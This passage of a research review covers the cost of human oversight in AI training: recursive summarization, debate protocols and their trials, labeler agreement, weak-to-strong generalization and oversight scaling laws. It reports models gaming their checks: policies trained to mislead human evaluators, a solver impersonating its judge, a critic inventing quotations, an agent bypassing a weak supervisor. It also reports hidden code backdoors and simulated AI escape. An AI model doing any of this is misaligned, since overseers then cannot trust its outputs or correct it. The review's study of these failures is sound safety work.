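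Without evidence, the judges could only guess. With the full arguments, Ought classified 69% of 49 claims correctly under one choice of settings for combining the judges' ratings. It accepted one of the 25 false claims, but only ten of the 24 true ones. Ought chose these settings after seeing the results, and two other choices gave 59% and 55%. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step.

The full arguments also took 1,552 judgments, about 32 per claim, to settle questions that one person could have answered by reading a single review. That much work would be worthwhile only if models could take over most of the judging, or if the material were too long or difficult for one person.

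### Summarizing whole books

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tested splitting with both people and models on a task that takes a person many hours. They trained versions of GPT-3 to summarize novels. A program cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarized each passage, then summarized groups of those summaries, and continued until it had one summary of the whole book.

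Labelers trained the model by writing summaries and by comparing pairs of summaries the model had written. At each level, they judged a summary only against the text the model had been given, either a passage or a set of shorter summaries, so they never had to read a whole book to provide a training label.

Labelers took over 12 hours on average to read a whole book and more than another hour to summarize it. At $20 an hour, one such training example cost at least $260. A single split task took less than a fiftieth of that time, so it cost about $5 at most. In the time needed to label 100,000 split tasks, labelers could have read and summarized no more than 2,000 whole books.

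All of this saving came from having the model do most of the tasks in the tree. A labeler needed about 6.5 minutes to read and summarize one passage, so 200 passages would have taken nearly 22 hours, longer than reading the whole book and summarizing it directly.

The labelers didn't have to work on the whole tree. Models trained only on the opening part of each book (10 to 13 passages and the first summary that combined them) summarized full books about as well as models trained on every level.

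Wu and colleagues tested their models on 40 popular books from 2020, which couldn't have been in the training data. Two labelers read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6 and over 15% received a 5, scores that some human summaries also received. On average, though, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones. They included many of the important events but often read like a list.

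This test required the labor that splitting the task had avoided during training. Eighty readings and summaries at 13 hours each come to 1,040 hours, or about $21,000.

None of these experiments tested amplification as its inventors described it. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei replaced the person with a program, and Ought had people do the work meant for models. Wu and colleagues used both people and models, but a program split the task, and they skipped the distillation step that would have trained a model to summarize a book directly.

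### Tasks that don't split

Some judgments depend on details that seem unimportant on their own. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for a character's hand, and the context shows that he means for a dance. Without that context, the model summarized the request as a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues also point out that a novel may show growing love or resentment through many small signs, each too minor to include in a chapter summary.

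Ought had the same problem with much shorter texts. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. The review called the activists "rich kids" and "brats", and a judge who saw only those quotations could easily believe the claim. Remarks scattered through the review made clear that the activists were older, but the second expert couldn't fit those remarks into a short quotation.

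Critics of amplification see a deeper problem, which is that people learn some skills through long practice and can't explain them as a series of steps. A strong Go player may recognize a good move without being able to split that judgment into questions a beginner could answer. A task with many parts can fail because nobody knows how to split one of them.

Christiano and colleagues reply that the splitting can be inefficient as long as it helps a little. If ten copies working together do 10% better than one, their answer is still worth learning from, and the next round starts from a better model. The trained model can also treat the problem as a whole, because the splits only provide its training examples, and it can learn shortcuts the person never used.

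This reply works for tasks where splitting is merely slow, but not where the missing context makes the combined answer worse than the one the model would have given alone, as may have happened with the marriage proposal. For such cases, Wu and colleagues suggest letting labelers consult the original text when the summaries seem confusing. They didn't try this, partly because their models could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time. Models can now read a whole novel at once, so they no longer need the tree to write the summary, but a labeler who hasn't read the novel still needs some help to judge the summary.

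### Errors that build up

Mistakes in the parts can lower the quality of the whole. Labelers rated the whole-book summaries well below the summaries from any single step. They also agreed with one another less when the summaries they worked from were incoherent, so errors in earlier steps made the labels worse too.

Suppose each answer is right only if all four of its parts are right, and a model gets 1% of the questions at the lowest level wrong. It will get 4% wrong one level up, 15% two levels up and 47% three levels up.

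*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* leaves open whether training can correct such errors before they grow. One possible fix is to have three copies of the model answer every part independently and have the person accept the majority answer. The error rate for each part then falls from 1% to 0.03%, and the combined answer is wrong only 0.12% of the time. In this simple model, the error rate falls from level to level as long as the model gets fewer than about 9% of the leaf questions wrong. The person's work hardly changes, since the model provides the extra answers.

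Majority voting assumes that the copies make errors independently, but copies of one model often make the same mistake, and then the vote won't correct it. Christiano and colleagues' program sometimes used a better check. When it looked for a route through the network, it tested whether the proposed first step was next to the starting point, which exposes a wrong answer even if every copy agrees on it. Developers can do this only where such a test exists.

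### Splitting as skilled work

Ought had hoped that participants would find good ways of splitting questions as they competed to win. They found some useful tactics, but many worked only for that game or for album reviews. Ought concluded that a few people, preferably with a background in probability and logic, needed to concentrate on developing strategies.

That makes each split more expensive. If the work takes an expert paid $100 an hour instead of a rater paid $20, the 10,000 training examples in the tree case cost $167,000 instead of $33,000. This is still far less than the $1 million it would cost to have the expert spend an hour judging each answer.

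A good strategy can also work for many questions, and a model can learn it. In 2019 Ought trained GPT-2 to split factual questions into parts, search Google for each part and combine the results. The system answered about 30% of the questions correctly. On estimation problems, such as how much all the world's beards weigh, the model's steps matched a person's 15% of the time. Ought considered these results weak evidence that the approach was promising, and GPT-2 was very small by today's standards.

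### Splitting in 2025 and 2026

The rubrics that developers now use for training are a simple, one-level form of splitting. An expert splits the question once, and graders reuse that split for every attempt at the task. Amplification instead needs a person, or a model trained to imitate one, to split the question and combine the answers for each new example.

Rubrics also have the weaknesses that the earlier work predicted. Mahmoud and colleagues' training neglected qualities that the criteria left out, as happens whenever a judgment is split into parts that don't cover everything. Combining the parts also takes judgment, which may be why Gunjal and colleagues got better results when a model gave an overall score than when a formula combined the parts.

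Another approach is to split the answer itself, as Google DeepMind did in its fact-checking trials by judging single sentences. Like rubric grading, this splits the judgment only once and doesn't use a series of models that each help to train the next.

People still do some of the splitting, as Surge AI's experts do when they write grading criteria. But models can take over much of it when given a good answer to start from, as in Gunjal and colleagues' medical experiment.

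## Debate as a way to spend less of the judge's time

Ought's trees of questions grew too large to manage, so it had two experts follow a single path through them. Debate follows a single path by design. Two models argue for opposite answers, each move narrows the dispute, and a person judges only the last point they disagree on.

### One path through the argument

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method as a game between two models. Both answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A judge then decides which model gave the most true and useful information. One model's win is the other's loss, and training rewards each for winning.

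"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two debaters arguing over where someone should go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which is warmer. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has no reply that would change the judge's mind. If Alice had suggested Hawaii instead of answering Bob, she would have lost, because Bali would still have beaten Alaska.

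All the possible points and replies form a tree far too large to show a person, so a debate covers only one path through it. In the earlier tree of 5,461 questions, a path from top to bottom contains seven questions. One path is good evidence about the whole tree only if both debaters play well, since each then attacks the other's weakest points. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where an amateur can't evaluate professional moves but can count the final score to see who won.

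All of this depends on lies being harder to tell successfully than to refute, which the researchers thought needed to be tested by experiment. They also planned to save human time by training a reward model to predict the judge's verdicts, so that people would judge only some of the debates. After training, the debating model can answer questions without a debate or a judge.

### What a limited judge can settle

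Irving and colleagues support their proposal with a result from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. Suppose the judge is a computer program limited to polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, the judge can answer only the questions in the class P. If a model proposes a solution and the judge checks it, the judge can settle the questions in NP. If two models debate, the judge can settle everything in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if solving them takes exponential time.

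Counting prime numbers shows how this works. There are six primes below 16, but suppose Alice claims there are seven. She has to divide her total between the two halves of the range, and says there are four primes from 0 to 7 and three from 8 to 15. Bob points to the second count, which is wrong. Alice divides it again, into one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob points to the second part. After two more rounds, Alice is claiming that 15 is prime, and the judge only has to check that claim. If Alice had told the truth at the start, Bob would have had nothing false to point to. The same debate about the first billion numbers takes about 30 rounds, and the judge still checks only one number.

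The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, however much computation that takes, and that the judge makes no mistake at the end. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and don't expect real models to solve everything in PSPACE. Any evidence the debaters reveal must also be genuine. For example, two models can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the judge never sees the coin.

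### A fixed number of human judgments

A real model has limited computing power, so it could be right and still lose a debate because finding the winning reply would take too long. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents debates that avoid this. The honest debater needs little more computing than it would take to solve the problem, even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing. The number of human judgments stays fixed however long the solution is.

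"Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate" gives the example of a model that drafts legal contracts, where one misplaced comma can cost millions. If a contract has 3,000 sentences and a lawyer paid $100 an hour spends a minute on each, one training label costs $5,000. In doubly-efficient debate, one model defends the contract, another challenges it, and the lawyer sees only a small, fixed number of sentences. If that number is ten, the label costs about $17, even for a contract twice as long.

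The debaters must be able to write out their reasoning in steps that people with unlimited patience could check. The models must also predict how people would judge most of those steps, because the models consult a real person only at the end.

Later theory treats human labor as the quantity to minimize. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) models human judgment as an oracle that a debate should consult as few times as possible. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how many bits of a debate the judge has to read. If a circuit of *s* simple logic gates can compute the answer, the judge needs at most

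log₂(s) + 3 bits

Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one that he says is wrong. For a circuit with about a million gates, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which gate Bob means and three more to check its output against its two inputs. For a billion gates, the total rises only from 23 bits to 33. But the time a person needs per bit varies. Checking a logic gate takes a moment, while deciding whether one step of a legal or scientific argument is sound could take an expert an hour.

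### Flaws that neither side can find

In a debate, the honest side can win only if it can find the other side's error. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tested debate with human debaters and judges and found that the honest side often can't do this. A dishonest debater can make an argument so complicated that its fatal error is very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated argument problem, had no solution for it, and thought it might seriously limit both debate and amplification.

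Suppose Alice supports a false conclusion with a 100-step argument, and one step is wrong. Neither debater knows which one. Bob may be sure that the conclusion is false, but if he has to pick one step for the judge to examine, he has only a 1% chance of picking the flawed one. The judge could check every step, but at ten minutes each that would take nearly 17 hours, and debate would no longer save any time. The judge could instead reject any long argument that Bob calls flawed, but then Bob could defeat honest arguments by calling them flawed too.

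Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscated arguments when the debaters can write out every step and check it themselves. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why this may be impossible. A model may reach an answer by a short route that people can't follow, while a version people could check would be too long even for the model to write. The debaters then have to split the question into simpler ones and explore one path, which makes obfuscated arguments possible again.

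Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras responded in 2025 with prover–estimator debate. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, only estimates how likely each smaller claim is to be true and doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice must then pick an estimate and argue that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. The UK government's AI Security Institute, where Irving works, describes the method on its website.

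In the 100-step example, Bob can give every step a 99% chance of being right. These estimates are fair, and together they mean that the conclusion can't be trusted. To win, Alice would have to find a step that deserves a different estimate, but she doesn't know where the flaw is either.

The guarantee holds only if the honest argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion much. An argument that needs 100 steps to all be right isn't stable, even if its conclusion is true. If Bob rates each step at 99% and the steps are independent, the whole argument appears only 37% likely to be right, although each estimate is off by one percentage point. An honest prover needs an argument that holds up despite small errors, such as one with several independent lines of evidence. If no such argument exists, the protocol may fail to establish a true claim.

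### Trials with human judges

The main trials compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer chosen at random, so the adviser is wrong half the time. Consultancy is meant to resemble a bad case of RLHF, in which a model tries to convince a rater who can't tell whether it is right.

| Trial | Judges without help | With one adviser | With debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human debaters, 2023 | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
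| AI debaters who could quote a story, 2024 | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI debaters on science and technology, 2026 | 41% or 51%, depending on the group | 49% | 58% |

The first row comes from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). The debaters, many from New York University's debate team, had read a science fiction story that the judges hadn't. They argued about a question with two possible answers and could show the judge short, verified quotations. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, accuracy was 78% with debate and 80% with consultancy, so debate no longer had a clear advantage.

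Michael and colleagues report that debates took 68% as many rounds as consultancies (2.7 compared with 4.0). Debaters wrote more per round, so the judge had only about 11% less text to read. Stopping early could cause mistakes. In a quarter of the debates that judges got wrong, they had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other.

Debates between models did help judges in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), published three months later. The trial used the same kind of stories, with GPT-4-Turbo writing 16 versions of each argument and submitting the most persuasive. The judges did just as well when they only read the finished debate as when they could ask questions during it, so a developer wouldn't have to pay them to take part. In tests with model judges, more persuasive debaters made the judges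 more accurate, while a more persuasive single adviser made them less accurate. This supports the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least when the judge can trust the quotations.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), judges read debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 on subjects such as nuclear fusion, but had no verified quotations. In one debate, one model cited Concorde's passenger flights, while the other insisted that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic airliner. Debate raised accuracy from 41% to 58%, a statistically significant improvement. Judges with a single adviser finished at 49%, but with 80 to 92 people in each group, that nine-point difference could be due to chance. Combining three judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65%, but this takes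 three people's time for each label.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also had judges assess claims about COVID-19 from the arguments alone, and found that judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy.

### How long a judged debate takes

Khan and colleagues provide the best evidence on judge time. Their judges made 6,476 judgments in over 1,000 hours, or at least nine minutes each, averaged over debates and consultancies. At $20 an hour, each judgment would cost about $3.10. Reading a whole story takes 15 to 30 minutes and would cost $5 to $10, so debate saved roughly 40% to 70% of the reader's time. Judges were 88% accurate with debate, close to the 89% or more expected of people who had read the story.

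These figures leave out training and selecting the judges. Khan and colleagues recruited 30 people, kept 21 and spent five weeks improving the procedure. Only 953 of the judgments came from the final test. A developer could also spend more of the judges' time to get more reliable verdicts. In debates that judges only read, keeping just the verdicts with at least 75% confidence raised accuracy to 94% but discarded 35% of the verdicts. At nine minutes per judgment, each verdict kept would take about 14 minutes.

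A short debate doesn't necessarily save the judge time, because the resulting label may carry little information. The debates in Carro and colleagues' trial had at most 600 words, which take about two and a half minutes to read. But by the uncertainty formula used earlier, a yes-or-no label that is right 58% of the time carries only 0.017 bits of information, compared with 0.47 bits for one that is right 88% of the time. If the errors were independent, a developer would need about 28 of the less accurate labels to get as much information as one of the more accurate ones.

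In the earlier worked example, 50,000 one-hour expert judgments of long episodes cost $5 million. If a debate let an expert decide in nine minutes, the human cost would fall to $750,000. If each debater used as much computing as the episode, the debates would add $750,000 in computing costs. But no trial has shown that nine minutes is enough to judge a long piece of technical work.

### Models as judges

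Developers can avoid most of the human judging by having a model judge the debates. In Khan and colleagues' trial, a GPT-4-Turbo judge was right 76% of the time, compared with 88% for people. The order of the answers affected model judges' choices, as it had in Lee and colleagues' experiment. Model judges also favored longer arguments, so the researchers set a word limit.

Results with model judges depend heavily on what the debaters know that the judge doesn't. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on reading, mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the adviser was randomly assigned a side. But when the debaters had no extra information, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested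 debate as a source of training labels and found that it helps only if the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Carro and colleagues tested several models as judges of the debates that had helped people. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, and that of the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. The drop for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance. These models knew much more about the subjects than the human judges did, so debates had less room to improve their accuracy, and a persuasive false argument could overturn more judgments that would have been correct.

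### Training by debate

All these trials used debate to help a judge choose an answer. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used it to train a model at Google DeepMind. The model, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, learned both to solve mathematics problems and to criticize solutions. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged whether each final answer was correct. For example, if six of its eight votes favored the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

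Without a critic, the solver soon learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge remained about as reliable as before, and accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%. The peak was 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when a program checked the answers.

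This training needed no human labels, but it needed more computing and a lot of care. Half of each batch trained the critic, and the researchers cut the learning rate fourfold to keep training stable, so accuracy took longer to peak. Early versions of the critic won almost every debate by writing long critiques, until the researchers limited them to between 50 and 150 words. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic began inventing quotations. Letting the solver reply helped the weakened judge, though the replies relied partly on capital letters and accusations.

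The researchers chose mathematics because they could check the results, but a developer who can check answers with a program doesn't need a debate. They consider it an open question whether the benefit extends to tasks without clear right answers, where a judge may find it harder to tell a sound argument from one that is merely persuasive.

### Has debate made labeling cheaper?

These studies don't show that debate has lowered any developer's labeling costs. People judged debates only in research trials, and the Google DeepMind experiment used a model as the judge instead. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman, who worked at Anthropic, described debate between AI systems with a human moderator as his group's main line of research in this area. The talk shows that a leading developer was interested in debate, but not that it used such debates to train its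 products.

Price may be one obstacle. A human-judged debate costs about $3.10, roughly 50 times as much as the 6-cent AI label in Lee and colleagues' comparison. A developer would have reason to pay that only for questions where cheaper labels are often wrong and the debaters can show the judge trustworthy evidence.

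## When more human time does not buy a correct judgment

Developers can pay for more labels, more time per label or better-qualified labelers. None of this helps if people would still get the answer wrong, so some critics conclude that price is not the central problem. Whether these critics are right depends on why people make mistakes.

Noise is error that varies from person to person, such as a careless click. Shared bias pushes most people toward the same wrong choice, perhaps because a confident answer sounds correct. Incomprehension leaves people guessing because they can't follow the work well enough to judge it. The table shows how often the majority is right when several people judge the same pair of answers.

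| Source of error | One person | Three people | Five people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise alone | 84% | 93% | 97% |
| Noise, plus a trap that catches everyone on one pair in ten | 76% | 84% | 87% |
| Incomprehension | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The 84% is an estimate based on InstructGPT, whose labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If two people are each right with probability *p* and make their mistakes independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

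p² + (1 − p)² = 0.73

This gives a *p* of 0.84. Paying for more judgments can reduce the effect of noise, though three judgments cost three times as much as one. With the trap, accuracy can't pass 90% however many people vote.

### How often labelers agree

People sometimes agree by chance, so researchers often report a measure called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

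A κ of 0 means people agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree. For a choice between two equally popular answers, chance agreement is 50%, so InstructGPT's 73% agreement rate corresponds to a κ of 0.46.

*Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports a κ of 0.27 for the preference dataset MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, in which three to five people judged each of 12,000 pairs. Both figures use a version of κ that counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones, so they aren't directly comparable with the InstructGPT figure.

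Many disagreements are mild. For *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), trained in-house annotators and people hired from the general public judged the same 209 pairs. The two groups agreed on 70% of pairs and gave opposite verdicts on only 4.5%. On the remaining quarter, one group chose a tie and the other had a preference.

People also contradict themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared the scores that the same person gave on similar prompts. In the PRISM dataset, the typical annotator's scores differed by at least 15 points on more than half of these pairs. In another dataset, PluriHarms, they differed by that much on about a third. Some of the differences may be justified, since similar prompts aren't identical.

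People can also disagree without anyone making an error. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out that they may read an ambiguous request differently or hold different values. If 60% of people prefer a blunt answer and 40% a gentle one, a majority vote hides the smaller group's preference. Collecting more labels will measure the split more precisely, but it won't make either group wrong.

Clearer instructions can reduce noise without many more hours of labeling. *Thomson* (2026) recommends checking draft guidelines for gaps before any expert uses them, then having experts try them on a small batch chosen for its difficult cases. If two experts still can't agree, a neutral third expert decides. A developer does most of this work only once for a large set of labels.

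### Training that makes wrong answers convincing

Shared biases do more damage during training, because training rewards the policy for exploiting them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF could make a model more convincing but no more accurate.

One policy answered two-choice questions about stories of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choices. The researchers trained it against a reward model based either on people's judgments of such arguments or on general chat preferences. Another policy wrote programs and earned a reward if they passed the two simplest tests available, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot.

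People then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. For the stories, 35 evaluators had three minutes per answer and could consult the text. For the programs, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes each and could run the code on their own tests.

| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
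|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgments of arguments | 43% → 59% | 41% → 65% |
| Stories, general chat preferences | 41% → 48% | 47% → 70% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31% → 46% | 30% → 48% |

Training barely changed how often the policies were right, but evaluators approved their outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often. Evaluators used their full three minutes on the stories both before and after training, and they spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs, so laziness doesn't explain the increase. A correct story judgment earned $3, or $60 an hour, and an incorrect one earned half that, so low pay doesn't explain it either. The trained policy's faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote.

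Paying more evaluators to vote could have made the story labels worse. If each evaluator has a 70% chance of approving any wrong answer, a majority of three will approve nearly 80% of the wrong answers.

However, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious flaws in how the policies were trained. The story policy was given only the opening of each story, which in 86% to 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models were never given the story, so they could reward a persuasive argument but couldn't check it. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short.

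When Chandna and colleagues repeated the chat-preference experiment with a newer model and the full stories, the policy's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. The original researchers had told them that the limited information was deliberate, because people who evaluate AI also work with limited information. The critics didn't repeat the human trials or retrain the other two policies. The trained policies did fool real people, but this doesn't show how often ordinary RLHF would produce such policies.

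### When the evaluators are experts

Hiring experts works well for some judgments. For *SciGen-Verifier* (2026), three specialists independently checked 300 examples of AI-generated scientific images and agreed 98.3% of the time, with a κ of 0.83.

Other expert judgments are much less consistent. In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), experts checked which claims appeared in AI-written answers to scientific questions. Average agreement between two experts was κ = 0.48. On a similar scale, agreement was 0.75 for questions about sepsis but 0.20 for immunology, although the immunology figure is based on 16 claims. Most of their disagreements were about whether an answer had stated a claim or failed to address it.

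For *Ideation Arena* (2026), 105 researchers, from PhD students to professors, compared AI-written research ideas. When at least two judged the same pair, they agreed on overall quality 56.8% of the time, with ties counted as half a vote for each side. Agreement was about 0.60 on another measure, which adjusts for chance. The ranking of the AI systems changed little when the panel changed, which suggests thousands of votes had averaged out a lot of noise. But a bias that most researchers shared would also produce a stable ranking.

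Low agreement between evaluators can come partly from unclear instructions, so it doesn't prove that they misunderstood the work. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a non-expert and a professional annotation team judged from abstracts whether research had "substantially resolved" questions in astronomy. Their agreement over 90 items was low (κ = 0.17), which the paper attributes partly to instructions that didn't specify how skeptical to be. Two leading AI models agreed more with each other (κ = 0.60) but much less with the professional team. A developer who measured only agreement between models would have greatly overestimated how reliable the labels were.

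Failing to understand the work is a bigger worry when it has no practical test. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that people could evaluate alignment research done by AI when experiments or formal proofs can check it. For conceptual research, people often have to rely on thinking the argument through, and experts already disagree about which existing alignment research is good. Leike expects that developers will eventually run out of better-qualified people to hire, however much they are willing to pay.

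### Errors that more time would fix

Many of these errors are arguably still a matter of cost. In the story experiment by Wen and colleagues, the correct answers came from three to five people who had no time limit. At 15 to 30 minutes per story and $20 an hour, their combined reading time would cost $15 to $50 per question, compared with $1 for a three-minute judgment. Accurate labels were available at a much higher price, which fits Shlegeris's argument that careful review is usually too expensive rather than impossible.

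The evidence is somewhat biased in favor of this view, though. Researchers can only measure people's mistakes if they know the right answers, so they choose tasks that a person or program can already judge. Experiments like these can't show how many important tasks nobody can judge.

The noise in preference datasets also fits the cost view, since developers can reduce it with repeated labels and better instructions. The disagreement over research ideas fits less well, because the panel already consisted of people a developer would hire to improve on ordinary labelers, and nobody knows whether more time would have made their judgments more accurate.

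### Training a strong model on weak labels

Weak-to-strong generalization is a different response to bad labels. The developer trains a strong model on them anyway and relies on it to learn what people meant without copying their mistakes. This could work for skills the model already has from pretraining.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI with a small model in place of the human. They trained the small model, the supervisor, on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a larger model, the student, on the supervisor's labels. To find the student's ceiling, they also trained a copy of it on correct labels. Their measure of success was the performance gap recovered:

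PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 90%, and the student reaches 75%, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A student that copied every mistake would score 60%, so its PGR would be 0.

On 22 language tasks, the largest students often had a PGR above 0.5. With the smallest supervisor, the median was about 0.25, but it rose to nearly 0.8 when the researchers reinforced the student's confident predictions during training, even where they contradicted the labels. In chess, the PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 0.4 when the student and supervisor were closer in size.

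The results were worst for training reward models on ChatGPT preference data, the task most relevant to RLHF. The PGR was usually about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2. Leike sees this as some evidence that RLHF will stop working well once models are much more capable than their labelers. The comparison is only an analogy, since people differ from small models, and in 2024 people could usually still tell whether a chatbot's answer was good.

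Buying more labels doesn't solve this problem. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell as it learned the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited labels, a student trained simply to match them should copy the supervisor perfectly, including its mistakes. They also warn that people's mistakes may be easier to copy than a small model's, because language models learn from so much human writing.

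Later work explains more about when the method fails. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows that, in its mathematical framework, several common methods don't converge on the right answer if the weak labels are biased. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes from theory that the supervisor has to be good and the student shouldn't train on the supervisor's labels for too long. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), some students did worse than their supervisors when the supervisors had learned from a different kind of data. *Trust Functions* (2026) proposes a way to avoid such failures by learning which weak labels to trust.

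AI agents have since achieved much higher scores. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods on chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding.

The method did not carry over to Anthropic's production training. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that it improved Claude Sonnet 4 by half a point, which could have been noise. They suspect they didn't draw out enough of what the model knew.

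The agents could also submit their predictions as often as they liked and receive a PGR, which the researchers calculated from correct labels that would not exist for a task nobody can judge. Even with these scores, one agent ignored the weak supervisor on mathematics problems and chose the most common answer, so Anthropic had to find and disqualify such entries. Some of the chat data came from HelpSteer2, whose labelers often disagreed, so a PGR of 0.97 on that data means nearly matching a model trained on people's imperfect choices.

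### Overseers that fall further behind

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how quickly oversight fails as the overseer becomes weaker than the model it oversees. They had AI models play four games in which one side tries to get past an overseer, and rated both sides on the Elo scale used in chess. An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent in a game wins about one time in eleven. A model's rating in a game can differ from its general ability, so the researchers fitted lines relating the two and used them to predict the overseer's chances against an opponent 400 points ahead in general ability.

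| Game | What the overseer has to do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the hidden killer in a group | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which debater is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulation | 9.4% |

A judge who guesses gets half of the debates right, so 51.7% is barely better than chance. These figures already account for intermediate steps, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so two steps that each have an 80% chance of success both succeed only 64% of the time. The predicted chances of success fall further as the gap grows.

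The trend in debate was more hopeful than its success rate, because more capable judges did better and more capable debaters were no better at fooling them. In the code game, more capable attackers won more often, mainly because more of their backdoors worked. The working backdoors were no harder to detect.

These were simple games between models instructed to deceive, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often people would fail with a real system. Engels and colleagues also varied the overseer's ability but did not test how much extra effort could make up for low ability. An overseer that spent a hundred times as long on each program might catch many more backdoors, and the developer would then have to decide whether that was worth the price.

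## What AI developers pay for human feedback and expertise

A longer review might catch more errors, but the developer has to pay for it on top of the computing used to train the model. AI developers seldom publish what they spend on human judgment, so most estimates start from the revenue of the vendors that supply the workers. The developers' own accounts can then provide an upper limit on that spending.

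### What the vendors take in

Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor are among the best-known data vendors. Mercor finds AI developers contractors who are often experts in software engineering, law or medicine. The contractors rate a model's answers or teach it a better approach, according to Palazzolo in *The Valuation Puzzle of Post-Training AI Startups*.

Mercor's revenue is the best documented because reporters at The Information saw the company's financial documents. According to their article, *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, so its 2025 revenue was about $361 million. About 91% of the half-year's revenue, or $559 million, came from companies that develop general-purpose AI models. Mercor has told potential investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google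 DeepMind.

Larger figures for Mercor are usually annualized, meaning one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Mercor says it had reached $2 billion on this measure, according to a July report, *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup* (Lazarus, 2026). That is about $167 million a month. Because Mercor is growing so fast, its revenue over the previous year will have been much less than $2 billion. The research firm Sacra estimates that the annualized figure reached $3 billion by the end of October.

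Zhu and Kang's *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* cites a Bloomberg report that Scale AI earned about $870 million in 2024 and expected $2 billion in 2025. Surge AI is privately held and doesn't publish its accounts.

| Vendor and period | Revenue | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
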